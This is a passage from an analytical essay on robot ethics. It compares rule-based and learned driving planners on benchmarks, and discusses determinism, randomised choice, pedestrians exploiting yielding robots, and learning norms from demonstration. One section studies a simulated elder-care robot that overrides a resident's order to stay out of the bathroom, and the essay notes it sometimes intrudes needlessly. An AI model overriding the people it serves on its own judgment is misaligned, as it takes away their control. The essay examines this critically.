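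However, a trained neural network can supply some of that judgement, for example by deciding whether a sound is a cry for help. A robot that uses one is no longer governed only by encoded rules, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The robot can still make mistakes, as the Legislated Planner did when it applied its rules to wrong positions. But a learned policy uses the same cameras and microphones, so it will also enter at the wrong moment if it can't tell a cry from the television.

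Whether a robot will meet cases its rules don't cover depends on its job. Kasenberg and Scheutz think it is infeasible to supply all the relevant norms in advance in any non-trivial human setting. But engineers can come close to a complete list for a robot arm in a locked cage, because they control what enters the cage. Makers of self-driving cars similarly restrict the job by specifying the roads, speeds and weather in which the software may drive.

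Giving a robot a narrow job makes surprises rarer but doesn't eliminate them if it works around people. Suppose a care robot meets a case its rules don't cover once in 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of continuous work. A thousand such robots working ten hours a day would together meet about one a day. Most of these cases would presumably be harmless, and calling a nurse would deal with many of the others.

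So the conclusion that a robot governed only by rules will sometimes act wrongly is true for robots among people, but it is weak, because a robot that learned from demonstrations will sometimes act wrongly too. Tubert recognises this, and presents the choice as a dilemma between codifying ethics, which nobody knows how to do, and letting machines learn as children do, by making ethical mistakes that we wouldn't tolerate from a machine. She tentatively favours trying to codify ethics. The brittleness argument counts against encoding rules only if it shows that rules fail more often or more seriously than learned conduct does when something unexpected happens.

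### Rules against learning on the road

A self-driving car's planner is the software that chooses its path and speed. Researchers have tested hand-written and learned planners in the same simulated traffic, so the two can be compared directly. The tests measure how well the car follows traffic norms, such as staying on the road and not hitting anyone, but they barely measure courtesy.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Each planner drove through the 1,118 scenes of the Val14 test set, each 15 seconds long, and was scored from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort and safety. Causing a collision usually reduces a scene's score to zero. When the other cars reacted to the planner, the best learned planner scored 72, while the Intelligent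 Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old, scored 77. IDM follows the middle of the lane, speeds up towards a target speed and slows down as it approaches the car ahead.

Dauner and colleagues then extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It works much like Winfield's robots. It generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five speeds with three lane positions, simulates each for four seconds, scores them with a hand-written formula and follows the best. If the best trajectory still leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. A version with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. But the learned component adjusted only the part of the planned path beyond two seconds, which the simulator's controller ignored, so the car drove exactly as it would have without the component.

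This result was striking because researchers often opened papers on learned planners by claiming that rules generalise badly. But it had serious limits, most of which Dauner and colleagues acknowledge. PDM-Closed could not change lanes. It was given a detailed map and the exact position of everything around it, and its scoring formula closely resembled the benchmark's. Most of the scenes were ordinary driving, where rules should do well.

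*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced interPlan, a set of 80 rare scenes with obstacles such as roadworks, jaywalkers and crashed cars. The planner PDM-Closed scored 42 on these scenes, down from 92. It scored zero at accident sites, where it followed its safe default of stopping and waited behind the wrecks for them to move. The critics were right that a planner with excellent scores can fail in cases its designers did not have in mind.

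But the learned planners did even worse. The best two scored 25 overall. One of them got past some of the accidents by changing lanes early and scored 18 on those scenes. All the learned planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan driving, which contains few if any crashed cars, so they had no examples of what to do.

Learned planners have since improved. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) collected scores for several of them in *Mosaic*, along with scores for their own system of the same name. At each step, that system picks between a trajectory from PDM-Closed and one from a largely learned planner.

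| Planner | How it gets its conduct | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-written | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Human driving | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Human driving | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Trial and error with a reward | 93.8 | no score given |
| Mosaic | Hand-written and learned | 94.2 | 54.1 |

A learned planner has beaten PDM-Closed on Val14, but it learned from rewards, not from human demonstrations. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports that its planner, which imitates people, averages 85.6 over six nuPlan tests, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed. The planner is ahead because PDM-Closed does badly on one set of hard scenes with traffic that doesn't react. On Val14 with reactive traffic, its reported gain over Diffusion Planner puts it at about 87, five points behind PDM-Closed, and it scores 38.4 on interPlan.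 More training on ordinary driving doesn't seem to help much with rare cases. According to *SAH-Drive* (2025), a learned planner called STR2 led Val14 after its developers enlarged the model and its training data, but was only slightly better than PDM-Closed on interPlan.

Two other results from 2026 extend the comparison beyond nuPlan's recorded scenes and perfect perception. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turned dashcam videos of roadworks into simulated scenes and tested planners trained only on nuPlan. A rule-based planner beat all the purely learned ones by 20 to 35 points, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism did best. PDM-Closed was safe in these scenes but very cautious.

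Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested whether rules need perfect perception. He took UniAD, a neural network that had learned to drive from human driving logs, kept its error-prone perception and replaced its planner with each of sixteen textbook methods. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. When a stationary car was in the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 runs and the best textbook planner in 13. Replacing the planner brought no gain when another car steered straight at the vehicle, and a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

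The stronger conclusion therefore doesn't hold for driving so far. Hand-written planners fail in cases their rules don't cover, but planners that imitate human drivers usually fail in those cases too, often more badly. Planners that combine the two approaches score best.

Some of PDM-Closed's failures also have a simple explanation. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAD-LAD* that many "hard" scenes only require the car to change lanes. They let a rule-based planner change lanes, had it look for a new route at every step, and relaxed its penalties for leaving its lane when the way was blocked. They also gave it manoeuvres extracted from recorded driving, so it isn't purely hand-written. They report the best results of any rule-based planner on interPlan. This shows that engineers can repair brittle rules, but they made this repair after PDM-Closed had failed in public, and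 the critics' complaint is that somebody has to see the failure first.

Ghosh and colleagues doubt that better rules will be enough where drivers have to interpret social norms or negotiate who goes first. nuPlan is a poor test of this because the other cars in its reactive scenes don't negotiate. They follow IDM, the formula that PDM-Closed extends. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced these cars with simulated drivers trained on recorded traffic, and report that the advantages of learned planners in complex interactions became clearer. Those interactions are also the part of driving most like passing people in a corridor.

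## What it means for a decision to be too deterministic

Critics also say that encoded rules make a robot's decisions too deterministic. They may have any of five complaints in mind:

- Determinism: the same input always produces the same action.
- Rigidity: the robot cannot depart from a rule when it should.
- Forced answers: the robot returns one best action where the values at stake leave several open.
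- Uniformity: every robot in a fleet makes the same mistake.
- Exploitability: people learn what the robot will do and take advantage of it.

Only the first of these five complaints is about determinism in the strict sense. The opposite of a deterministic policy is a stochastic one, which draws each action from a probability distribution. The other four complaints are about which action the robot takes, how many robots share a policy and how people respond to it.

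A trained neural network can have all five faults. Suppose a company trains a network on demonstrations, fixes its weights and installs it in a thousand care-home robots. The network gives a probability for each action, but the robots always take the most probable one, so they are deterministic. If the demonstrators always stayed out of a bathroom when told to, a robot may wait outside while a resident lies on the floor. It will rank two residents' requests even when neither matters more. All thousand robots may fail to recognise the same unusual walking frame, and residents will soon learn that the robots always back away in a corridor.

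An engineer can also write a rule that isn't deterministic, such as "If two residents call at once and neither is in danger, draw lots."

Strict determinism is hard to observe in a physical robot because its camera almost never delivers the same image twice. Winfield's dithering robot followed a fixed rule, but its runs still ended differently. Conversely, most programs compute their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce every draw. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) therefore argue that an algorithm with some randomness in it is still reproducible at a higher level of abstraction.

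### Rigidity and rule bending

People who work under rules sometimes break them to help someone. In 2006 the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison named this pro-social rule breaking. The term applies only when the person breaks the rule intentionally and for the good of others. About 60% of the rule-breaking cases in her study fitted that description.

In *Immune moral models?*, Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2022) argue that robots need a similar ability because engineers can't foresee every exception. They add that if a robot keeps trying to override the same rule, its engineers learn that the rule needs changing.

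To find out when people think rule breaking is justified, Ramanayake and colleagues asked 156 people to imagine handing out scarce COVID-19 vaccine. The official schedule put people at risk first, but respondents could divert doses to local celebrities who would promote vaccination. On average, respondents would postpone up to 50% of the scheduled people when those people faced a low risk, and up to 22% when they faced a high one. At every level of risk, respondents wanted the celebrities to persuade a large share of the public, between 33% and 44% on average. The researchers conclude that a robot should bend a rule only when the benefit is large and the harm small. But the form accepted only answers from 1 to 100, so respondents could not choose to postpone no one.

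Ramanayake and Nallur, in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, then built a simulated robot that bends rules. It follows an elderly resident around her home and records her daily activities. She goes into the bathroom, where she usually spends about ten minutes, and orders the robot not to follow. It can wait outside, go in or go to its charging station. They compared three versions:

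- The rule follower obeys her order until she lifts it.
- The utilitarian scores each action for her autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's own availability, which depends on its battery, and combines the scores.
- The rule bender has the same rules and similar scores, but also looks up the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions. It can override a rule if the experts approved of doing so and the gain suits its "character", which the designers set to 9 for wellbeing and 3 each for autonomy and availability.

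Each step of the simulation stands for 30 seconds.

| Situation | Rule follower | Utilitarian | Rule bender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ten-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| She never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| She takes 20 minutes, but is fine | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| Ten-minute visit, with past injuries in the bathroom | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

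When the resident never came out, the rule bender went in once she had been there about 15 minutes, while the utilitarian waited more than two hours. In another case, with the battery nearly flat, the utilitarian left to charge at once. The rule bender stayed near the resident longer, charged, and then went back to check on her.

The rule bender also walked in on a woman who was merely taking her time, and Ramanayake and Nallur concede that the other two robots did better there. They count the case with past injuries as a success. That is generous, because her visit was of ordinary length and the robot disobeyed a clear order to find nothing wrong. (The utilitarian's figure for that case is odd, since step 82 comes long after a ten-minute visit should have ended.)

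The comparison also favours rule bending. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave the rule follower an incomplete set of rules. With the added exception "unless she has been inside for 15 minutes", it would have handled the emergency equally well. None of the robots could knock or call through the door, which is what a human carer would do first.

Still, the rule bender shows that a robot can be both flexible and deterministic. As described, its mechanism involves no chance, so it bends the same rule at the same moment whenever the scores, stored cases and character settings are the same.

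### Forced answers

Suppose a care robot has half an hour free and can either take one resident into the garden or help another phone her sister. If it gives each option a numerical score, it has to rank one above the other or rank them exactly equal, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks two options can be related in a fourth way besides better, worse or equal, which she calls being "on a par". Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, explain it with her comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other. If they were equal, a slightly more creative Michelangelo would be more creative than Mozart, but he doesn't seem to be. They are still comparable, since Michelangelo is clearly more creative than a talentless composer. Similarly, a slightly longer walk in the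 garden is better than a shorter one, but that doesn't make it better than the phone call. A robot that scores the call and the shorter walk at 7.0 and the longer walk at 7.1 will choose the longer walk over the call, even though the 0.1 difference doesn't show that the walk is better.

Teaching a robot to recognise parity would be difficult. The shorter walk is on a par with the call, and the call with the longer walk, but the two walks are not on a par with each other. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, so engineers would need training data about pairs of options. Laitinen and Sahlgren also point out that measurable differences are a poor guide to value even without parity. For example, a first car is very useful to its owner, but a tenth adds almost nothing.

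Chang advises a person facing a hard choice to commit to one option, and so create a new reason for choosing it. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a robot can't do this, because it has no will or authority of its own. Its designers can't really do it in advance either. If they program the robot always to prefer walks to calls, it no longer treats the choice as hard, and it may face a new hard choice between a walk and a slightly better call. The robot could phone its user and ask, but that would make it less autonomous.

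They end by suggesting a simpler approach, which they think deserves a closer look. The robot could treat both options as good enough and flip a coin. But it would first have to recognise that the choice is hard, and a coin can't help with that. Once it has, it hardly needs the coin, because it could take whichever option comes first alphabetically without picking a worse one. Repeatedly choosing this way might be unfair to the residents, but that is a separate problem.

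The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum wants machines to make some life-and-death choices at random. In *Randomness*, an interview published by the French telecoms company Orange, he discusses a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. He argues that no criterion for choosing the victim would be ethically flawless, and that a machine applying one would become a moral agent. If the car draws lots instead, he argues, good and bad remain human concepts.

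Grinbaum's interviewer, the data analyst Frédéric Serval, objected that a computer's random sequence comes out the same on a colleague's machine. Grinbaum replied that apparent randomness is enough, as long as users believe the choice is random. This seems weak, because someone who knew the seed could predict the victim, or choose one. Drawing lots also still requires most of the moral judgement, because an engineer has to decide which outcomes enter the draw and at what odds. Giving equal odds to hitting one person and hitting five is itself controversial. Grinbaum accepts that trust is a problem, and says that people often find random draws unacceptable and even unfair.

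### The same mistake across a fleet

Creel and Hellman study hiring and lending, where one program can replace thousands of human decision-makers. They argue that a manager who arbitrarily interviews only people with purple shoelaces doesn't usually wrong those she rejects, because applicants have no general right to a decision made for good reasons. They worry about a program that makes such decisions across a whole sector, because the people it misjudges lose most of their opportunities. Such a program could satisfy the standard measures of fairness between groups and still misjudge the same individuals every time. Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same provider to screen candidates.

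Delivery robots could do something similar on the pavement. Suppose a town has 100 of them, and each fails to make way for 1% of pedestrians. If they all run the same network, every robot may obstruct the same 1% and nobody else. If their failures were independent, each pedestrian would have trouble with one robot on average, and about 37% would have trouble with none. The total number of failures is the same in both cases, but with identical robots they all fall on a few people, perhaps everyone with a certain kind of walking frame. However, a single software update can fix all 100 robots.

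One proposed remedy is a lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed for reasons of fairness. If two patients need the same kidney and their claims are nearly equal, always giving it to the one with the slightly stronger claim leaves the other with no chance at all. Broome proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims:

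chance of person i = cᵢ / (sum of everyone's claims)

In a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims, patients with claims of 0.51 and 0.49 have a 51% and a 49% chance of winning. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that if one claim is far stronger, it would be very unfair for the weaker one to win. With claims of 0.99 and 0.01, the weaker claim would win, on average, once in a hundred draws.

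Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery that gives half the places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the rest among those near the cut-off. In their simulations, with places for a quarter of the candidates, this lowered the expected benefit by about 2%. When there were more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%. On Swiss unemployment assistance data, where a model had to predict who needed help, the loss of benefit was 0.8%. They suspect that some of this loss is not real, because the predictions are too uncertain to identify who has the strongest claim.

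They don't accept ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute, because human biases concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups. They also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where defendants aren't competing with each other and each is entitled to a judgement on his own case.

A care robot's free half-hour is scarce in their sense, and a weighted lottery would stop the same resident from missing out every evening. A rota would also do this, more reliably and without randomness. Lotteries have a clearer advantage when the good is available only once, or when several decision-makers can't coordinate.

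Random choices do little for the pedestrian with the walking frame, because she isn't competing for anything scarce and randomness won't help if no robot recognises her frame. The company should repair the detector or install different detectors in different robots, and each robot could still be fully deterministic.

### The robot that always yields

Camara and Fox (2022) warn that pedestrians may take advantage of very safe vehicles and slow them down, even to a halt. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

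A small constructed example shows how chance could help. A person and a robot arrive at a narrow doorway together. If she pushes ahead and the robot yields, she gains 1. If both push, they bump into each other and she loses 9. If she waits, she gets 0. Suppose the robot pushes with probability p. Then, for her,

value of pushing = (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−9) = 1 − 10p

So she benefits from pushing only while p is below 0.1. She gains 1 every time against a robot that always yields. If the robot pushes in 15% of encounters, she loses 0.5 on average by pushing, so she does better to wait, provided she knows the odds.

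If the loss from a collision is L instead of 9, the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + L). With a loss of 999, the robot needs to push only once in a thousand encounters. The designer can therefore make collisions rarer by making them worse, but the expected harm has to stay close to what the other person gains by pushing, or the threat won't deter them.

Predictability alone doesn't make the robot exploitable. A robot that always pushes is as predictable as one that always yields, but people can't get past it by pushing. However, it bumps into anyone who doesn't notice it.

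*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara et al., 2018) presents a fuller model of this kind, called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing point, and on every turn each chooses to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares), whereas in the doorway the designer fixes p and there is only one decision. The model measures every outcome as time lost, with a few seconds for a delay and many for a crash.

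A program works backwards from the crossing point to find probabilities of yielding for both sides, such that neither could do better by changing its own. Each side's chance of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as they get closer. Once only one of them has yielded, the other goes first. The threat is credible because there is always some chance, often tiny, that neither yields.

Soni and Fox (2026) tried this on a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, with 27 pedestrians who each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps, one to each floor tile. A passenger could cut the motors at any time. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested encounters and the vehicle in 43%. Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, roughly as the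 model predicts.

The pedestrians' behaviour best fit a "crash" penalty of only 3 seconds, although the vehicle's program assumed 100. Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds for a real collision. They suggest that the pedestrians trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle, or were avoiding an intrusion on their personal space more than an injury. If the second explanation is right, a vehicle could keep pedestrians from taking its turn to go by coming uncomfortably close, without hitting anyone.

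The passenger made three emergency stops. All three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing him on purpose, and would have been less aggressive if he had not been able to stop the vehicle. They had worked out that he would always yield. But Soni and Fox did not include a vehicle that always yields as a comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the threat reduced exploitation.

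Even if the threat works, the designer has chosen to put people at risk to save a robot time. Only people who understand the threat can respond to it. If the robot in the doorway pushes forward in 15% of encounters, and a thousand small children, blind people and residents with dementia walk ahead without noticing it, it will bump into about 150 people who weren't trying to exploit it. Frightening people by coming too close is less serious than hitting them, but it is hard on the frail.

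Soni and Fox explain that, in the model, a stronger party, such as a car, also yields less often when it faces a weaker one. This is awkward because most people would expect the driver of a heavy vehicle to take more care around pedestrians. A robot in a care home could instead say "May I come through?" and wait, and its owners could accept that it will sometimes be late.

### Repeatability, responsibility and judgement

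One advantage of determinism is that it makes testing easier. If a deterministic robot fails in a simulator, engineers can replay the same situation, change the software and see whether the fault is gone. Rare random actions are much harder to test. If a robot pushes into someone once in a thousand encounters on average, there is a 37% chance that a trial of a thousand encounters will include no contact. Engineers would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

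Determinism also helps a robot treat like cases alike. Two residents who make the same request in the same circumstances should get the same answer, and a resident who is treated worse can fairly ask why. A lottery may be the best anyone can do when two patients need the same kidney, because it gives them equal chances, but it is a poor reason to help one resident up from the floor and not the other.

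After an accident, investigators can feed the recorded input to a deterministic robot and watch it choose the same action again. With a stochastic robot they also need the random seed, which engineers can record, and the law may require such records anyway. The investigators may then find that the robot pushed ahead because it drew 0.07, which was below the threshold of 0.1. The draw explains the action only in part, because somebody also had to set the threshold. Grinbaum's lottery might remove the machine from moral judgement, but that person would still be responsible.

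Randomness adds variety to a robot's actions without adding judgement. Suppose the robot outside the bathroom disobeyed the resident on one visit in ten, chosen at random. It would walk in on a tenth of the residents who were fine and leave on the floor nine-tenths of those who had fallen. The rule bender did better because it considered how long the resident had been inside.

The same problem can arise when a robot learns a stochastic policy from people. Suppose four out of five demonstrators walked around people talking in a corridor, and the fifth cut through because she was late for a meeting. If nothing in the recordings shows that she was late, a robot that chooses its actions at random in those proportions will cut through one conversation in five, whether or not it is in a hurry.

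## How a robot learns norms from demonstration

A robot that cuts through one conversation in five has learned what the demonstrators did, but not why. Copying is the simplest way to learn from people. Other methods try to infer what the demonstrators were aiming at, or which limits they kept to. The case for all of them runs as follows:

1. People can show conduct that they can't put into rules.
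2. Their conduct carries information about the norms they follow.
3. A learning program can extract that information and apply it to new situations.

If all three are true, a robot can acquire norms that no engineer could have written down.

The first premise is plausible, since nearly everyone can walk past a stranger politely but few could say in centimetres how much room they leave. A demonstration also supplies measurements that a written rule omits. For example, a few hundred recorded detours show roughly how wide people think "the floor between them" is.

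The second premise relies on the fact that people often give something up to follow a norm. Someone who walks around two people talking loses three seconds, and if she gains nothing else by it, a norm is a good explanation. The third premise is about software, so whether it is true depends on the method. Critics dispute both premises, mainly because people's conduct also reflects haste, habit and bad manners.

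### Raising a robot like a child

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) argue that recordings aren't enough and that a robot should acquire its values much as a child does, by dealing with people. They object to rules like Asimov's laws because, to follow them, a robot would need to understand them fully, reason perfectly and perceive its surroundings accurately at all times.

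They list seven competences such a robot needs. It needs a simple "physiology" of internal variables and simulated hormones, so that some things are good or bad for the robot itself. It needs values that develop through interaction. It also needs counterparts of social emotions such as shame and pride. They describe shame as expecting social punishment and pride as expecting social reward. Finally, the robot has to learn by watching others, perceive who caused what, predict the results of actions and work out other people's goals.

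Their main example has the robot watching one person hit another. The robot keeps a number, Q(s, a), for how well action a turns out in situation s. When it hears the victim cry out, it lowers the number for hitting, just as it would if it had done the hitting itself. The size of the robot's own emotional reaction depends on surprise:

reaction = value of what happened − value of what the robot expected

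If this robot saw someone in the corridor walk between two people talking, and both of them frowned, it would learn that cutting through is bad, while a robot that only copies would learn to cut through. But the first robot would have to notice the frowns, and polite people often hide their annoyance.

Watching others can also teach the wrong lesson. Balkenius and his co-authors cite an experiment from 1961 in which children aged three and a half to six watched someone attack a doll. Those children were more likely to attack the doll themselves when they later played with it. (The doll, of course, didn't cry out.)

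In *From social interaction to ethical AI*, Rolf, Crook and Steil set out a research programme in which robots would receive social rewards. They propose "needs" as a way to connect those rewards with goals that a robot can pursue and talk about. They also think plain trial-and-error learning is too limited for this.

Both papers propose robots that somebody would still have to build and raise. Tubert's worry about machines that learn from ethical mistakes applies fully here, because a robot that learns as a child does would make many of them. Balkenius and his colleagues expect robots with different histories to develop different values. That would prevent a whole fleet from making the same mistake, but somebody would have to test each robot separately.

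### Copying what people did

Behaviour cloning is much less ambitious. Engineers record the situation s and the demonstrator's action a at each moment t, then adjust the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise

loss = − Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose 90 of 100 demonstrators walk around the two people talking and 10 walk between them. The loss is lowest when the policy gives the detour a probability of 0.9. The formula has no terms for norms, seconds or conversations. The robot may still behave well in a new corridor, but only if the network treats that corridor as similar to the recorded ones.

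Many navigation networks output a single path instead of probabilities, and are trained to minimise the squared distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. The prediction that minimises this error is the average of the recorded paths. If two people are talking in a hall with room on both sides, half the demonstrators might pass behind the person on the left and half behind the person on the right. The average of their paths runs between the two people, where nobody walked. Engineers can avoid this by having the network output several possible paths with a probability for each.

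*Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a cloned policy can miss. The researchers studied OmniVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters that steers mobile robots. They took camera images from SCAND, a collection of recordings of people steering robots along pavements, and digitally replaced pedestrians with objects such as bins, traffic cones and fire hydrants. The geometry stayed the same, so any difference in the predicted path had to come from what the obstacle looked like.

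OmniVLA made almost no distinction between people and objects, leaving people 0.2 cm more room on average. Its detours depended mainly on contrast with the background, so they were wider around a pedestrian who stood out than around the same pedestrian in duller colours.

Yet simple probes that Wang and colleagues trained on the network's internal activity could distinguish people from objects, most easily around the ninth layer. Other probes predicted an approaching collision with about 74% accuracy. Cloning had trained the network to reproduce paths, which it learned to do while making little use of this information.

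Wang and colleagues then retrained the model in two stages. In the first, they showed it 26,663 pairs of edited and unedited scenes and penalised it unless its path left the person at least 15 cm more room than the object. In the second, they used later frames of each recording to label earlier ones. They trained the model to slow down and swerve if the robot was about to come within 30 cm of an obstacle, and to stop if it was about to come within 15 cm. They tested each version on 4,902 recorded frames.

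| Version | Predicted paths within 0.6 m of an obstacle | Score for treating people and objects differently |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,460 | 52.8% |
| First stage only | 2,580 | 96.0% |
| Second stage only | 1,043 | 36.0% |
| Both stages | 334 | 93.0% |

Near-collisions fell by 86%, but the gain in courtesy is smaller than the last column suggests. The final model left people only 4.5 cm more room than objects, a difference a pedestrian would hardly notice. Most of the evaluation compared predicted paths with recordings, so pedestrians could not react to the robot. On a real four-legged robot, the original model reached its goal in one of five encounters with a pedestrian and had one collision, while the retrained model reached its goal in all five without a collision.

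These results are weaker evidence for learning norms from demonstration than they seem. Human operators showed the robot how to drive, but the engineers decided that it should leave more room around people than around bins, and wrote that into the training penalty. They also had to add stopping, which the operators had rarely demonstrated. So the retrained model is partly an example of designers encoding their own norm in a network's weights.

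### Inferring a reward from conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reasons for a demonstrator's actions by looking for a reward function under which those actions make sense. The program can then use that reward function to plan in corridors where nobody recorded a demonstration.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, explain the most common version, maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The engineers first choose features of a route, such as how long it takes and whether it passes between people talking. The reward is a weighted sum of those features. If the robot's movements have no random element, the probability of a route is

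P(route) = exp(w · φ(route)) / Z

Here φ(route) is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Better routes are more likely, but worse ones are still possible, so the method allows for people who sometimes take a poor route. "Maximum entropy" means the model matches the demonstrators' average features and assumes as little as possible beyond that.

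The program starts with a guess for the weights and compares the features of the routes it predicts with those of the recorded routes. If the predicted routes cut through more often than the recorded ones, it increases the penalty for cutting through. It repeats this process until the features match.

The corridor makes a good worked example. Suppose the detour takes three seconds longer, and that each second costs one point:

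P(route) ∝ exp(−seconds − w × cutting through)

"Cutting through" is 1 for a route between the talkers and 0 for a detour. With w at zero, the model expects about 95% of people to cut through. With w at 3, it expects half. The odds of a detour are exp(w − 3) to 1, and since 90 people went round and 10 didn't, the odds should be 9 to 1. Therefore

w = 3 + ln 9 ≈ 5.2

The program has inferred that walking between two people talking is about as bad as losing 5.2 seconds. In a corridor where the detour takes ten seconds longer, the odds of a detour are exp(5.2 − 10), or about 0.008 to 1. The robot therefore goes round less than 1% of the time, even though the people it learned from nearly always respected the norm.

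The demonstrators might have done the same, but the recordings don't show it because all of them faced a three-second detour. The penalty of one point per second was also an assumption. If the penalty is a tenth of a point per second, a different w fits the recordings equally well but gives very different predictions.

| Extra time for the detour | Robot goes round, at 1 point per second | Robot goes round, at 0.1 point per second |
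|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 90% | 90% |
| 5.2 seconds | 50% | 88% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 82% |
| 25 seconds | almost never | 50% |

Engineers can settle this by recording people in several corridors with detours of different lengths. But even with better data, the robot will still treat breaking the norm as a penalty to weigh against time, and it will break the norm whenever the time saved outweighs that penalty.

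*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment with Pac-Man, a computer game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special capsule, the player can briefly eat the ghosts too, for 200 points each. The researchers made "Don't eat ghosts" the norm but didn't give it to the learning program, which had to infer it from 100 recorded games.

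No person played those games. The researchers trained another program with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, then had it make a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. From its games, IRL inferred these weights, which are all on the same scale:

| Event | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +2.84 |
| Winning the game | +55.07 |
| Losing the game | −234.34 |
| Eating a ghost | −970.59 |

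The penalty for eating one ghost offsets the reward for about 342 dots, and the maze has only 97. Even clearing the maze and winning wouldn't make up for it. Other rewards could still outweigh the penalty in principle, but it is so large that it works almost like a ban in this game. A player trained on these weights ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored an average of 1,269, where the maximum without eating ghosts is about 1,370. A player trained on the ordinary rewards averaged 1,676.

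Noothigattu and colleagues then trained a third program to choose which of the two players would move at each step. They used a number λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much the norm counted relative to the score. When λ was below 0.215, the combined player ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. At moderate settings, it played for points while the ghosts were inedible and switched to the norm-following player as soon as a ghost became edible. Observers could see which player was in control, but not why that player chose its moves.

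The program learned a hidden norm from behaviour alone. But the researchers had included "number of ghosts eaten" among the four features it could use, so it only had to learn how much weight to give that feature. A robot in an office could learn to go round conversations this way only if someone had already included conversations as a feature. The demonstrations were also far more uniform than human ones. Later researchers used human demonstrations, for example to teach a program altruism from people's play in the cooking game *Overcooked*.

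### Learning a limit

A constraint would make the robot behave differently in the long corridor. It would go round when the detour took ten seconds longer, and also when it took a minute longer. If there were no other way, it would wait. Formally, the robot maximises its reward, but only over routes that satisfy

total cost of violations ≤ α

When the budget α is zero, the robot may not commit any violation, however much time it would save. The earlier formula instead subtracts a penalty for a violation from the reward.

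Programs can also learn constraints of this kind from demonstrations. In 2020, Scobee and Sastry published a method that starts with a known task, such as reaching the end of the corridor quickly, and looks for the prohibitions that best explain why people didn't take the quickest route. If C is a set of prohibitions, then

P(route | C) = exp(−seconds) / Z(C) if the route obeys C, and 0 if it doesn't

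Each prohibition removes some routes, which makes the remaining ones more probable. Suppose all 100 demonstrators had taken the detour. Without a ban on cutting through, the model gives each of them only a 5% chance of doing so, and the chance that all 100 would is practically zero. With the ban, the detour is certain, so the program infers the ban. Given the same recordings, maximum-entropy IRL would keep raising the penalty w until the software stopped it, because any finite penalty leaves some chance of cutting through.

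With the original recordings, however, the program has to reject the ban, because ten people cut through and the ban gives that a probability of zero. A strict method would conclude that there is no ban even if only one demonstrator in a hundred ran between the talkers, and she was carrying a defibrillator. The engineers can leave her out as an exception or an error, but then they are deciding what the norm is.

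Glazier and colleagues designed their method for norms that people sometimes break. Like Scobee and Sastry, they assume that the robot already knows the reward for its task. The program learns only a penalty to subtract from it:

reward with norms = reward for the task − learned penalty

This separates the norm from the job, so engineers can reuse the learned penalties in a different setting. The program also converts each penalty into a probability that a given action, place or feature is forbidden, so penalties can be compared across settings with different scales.

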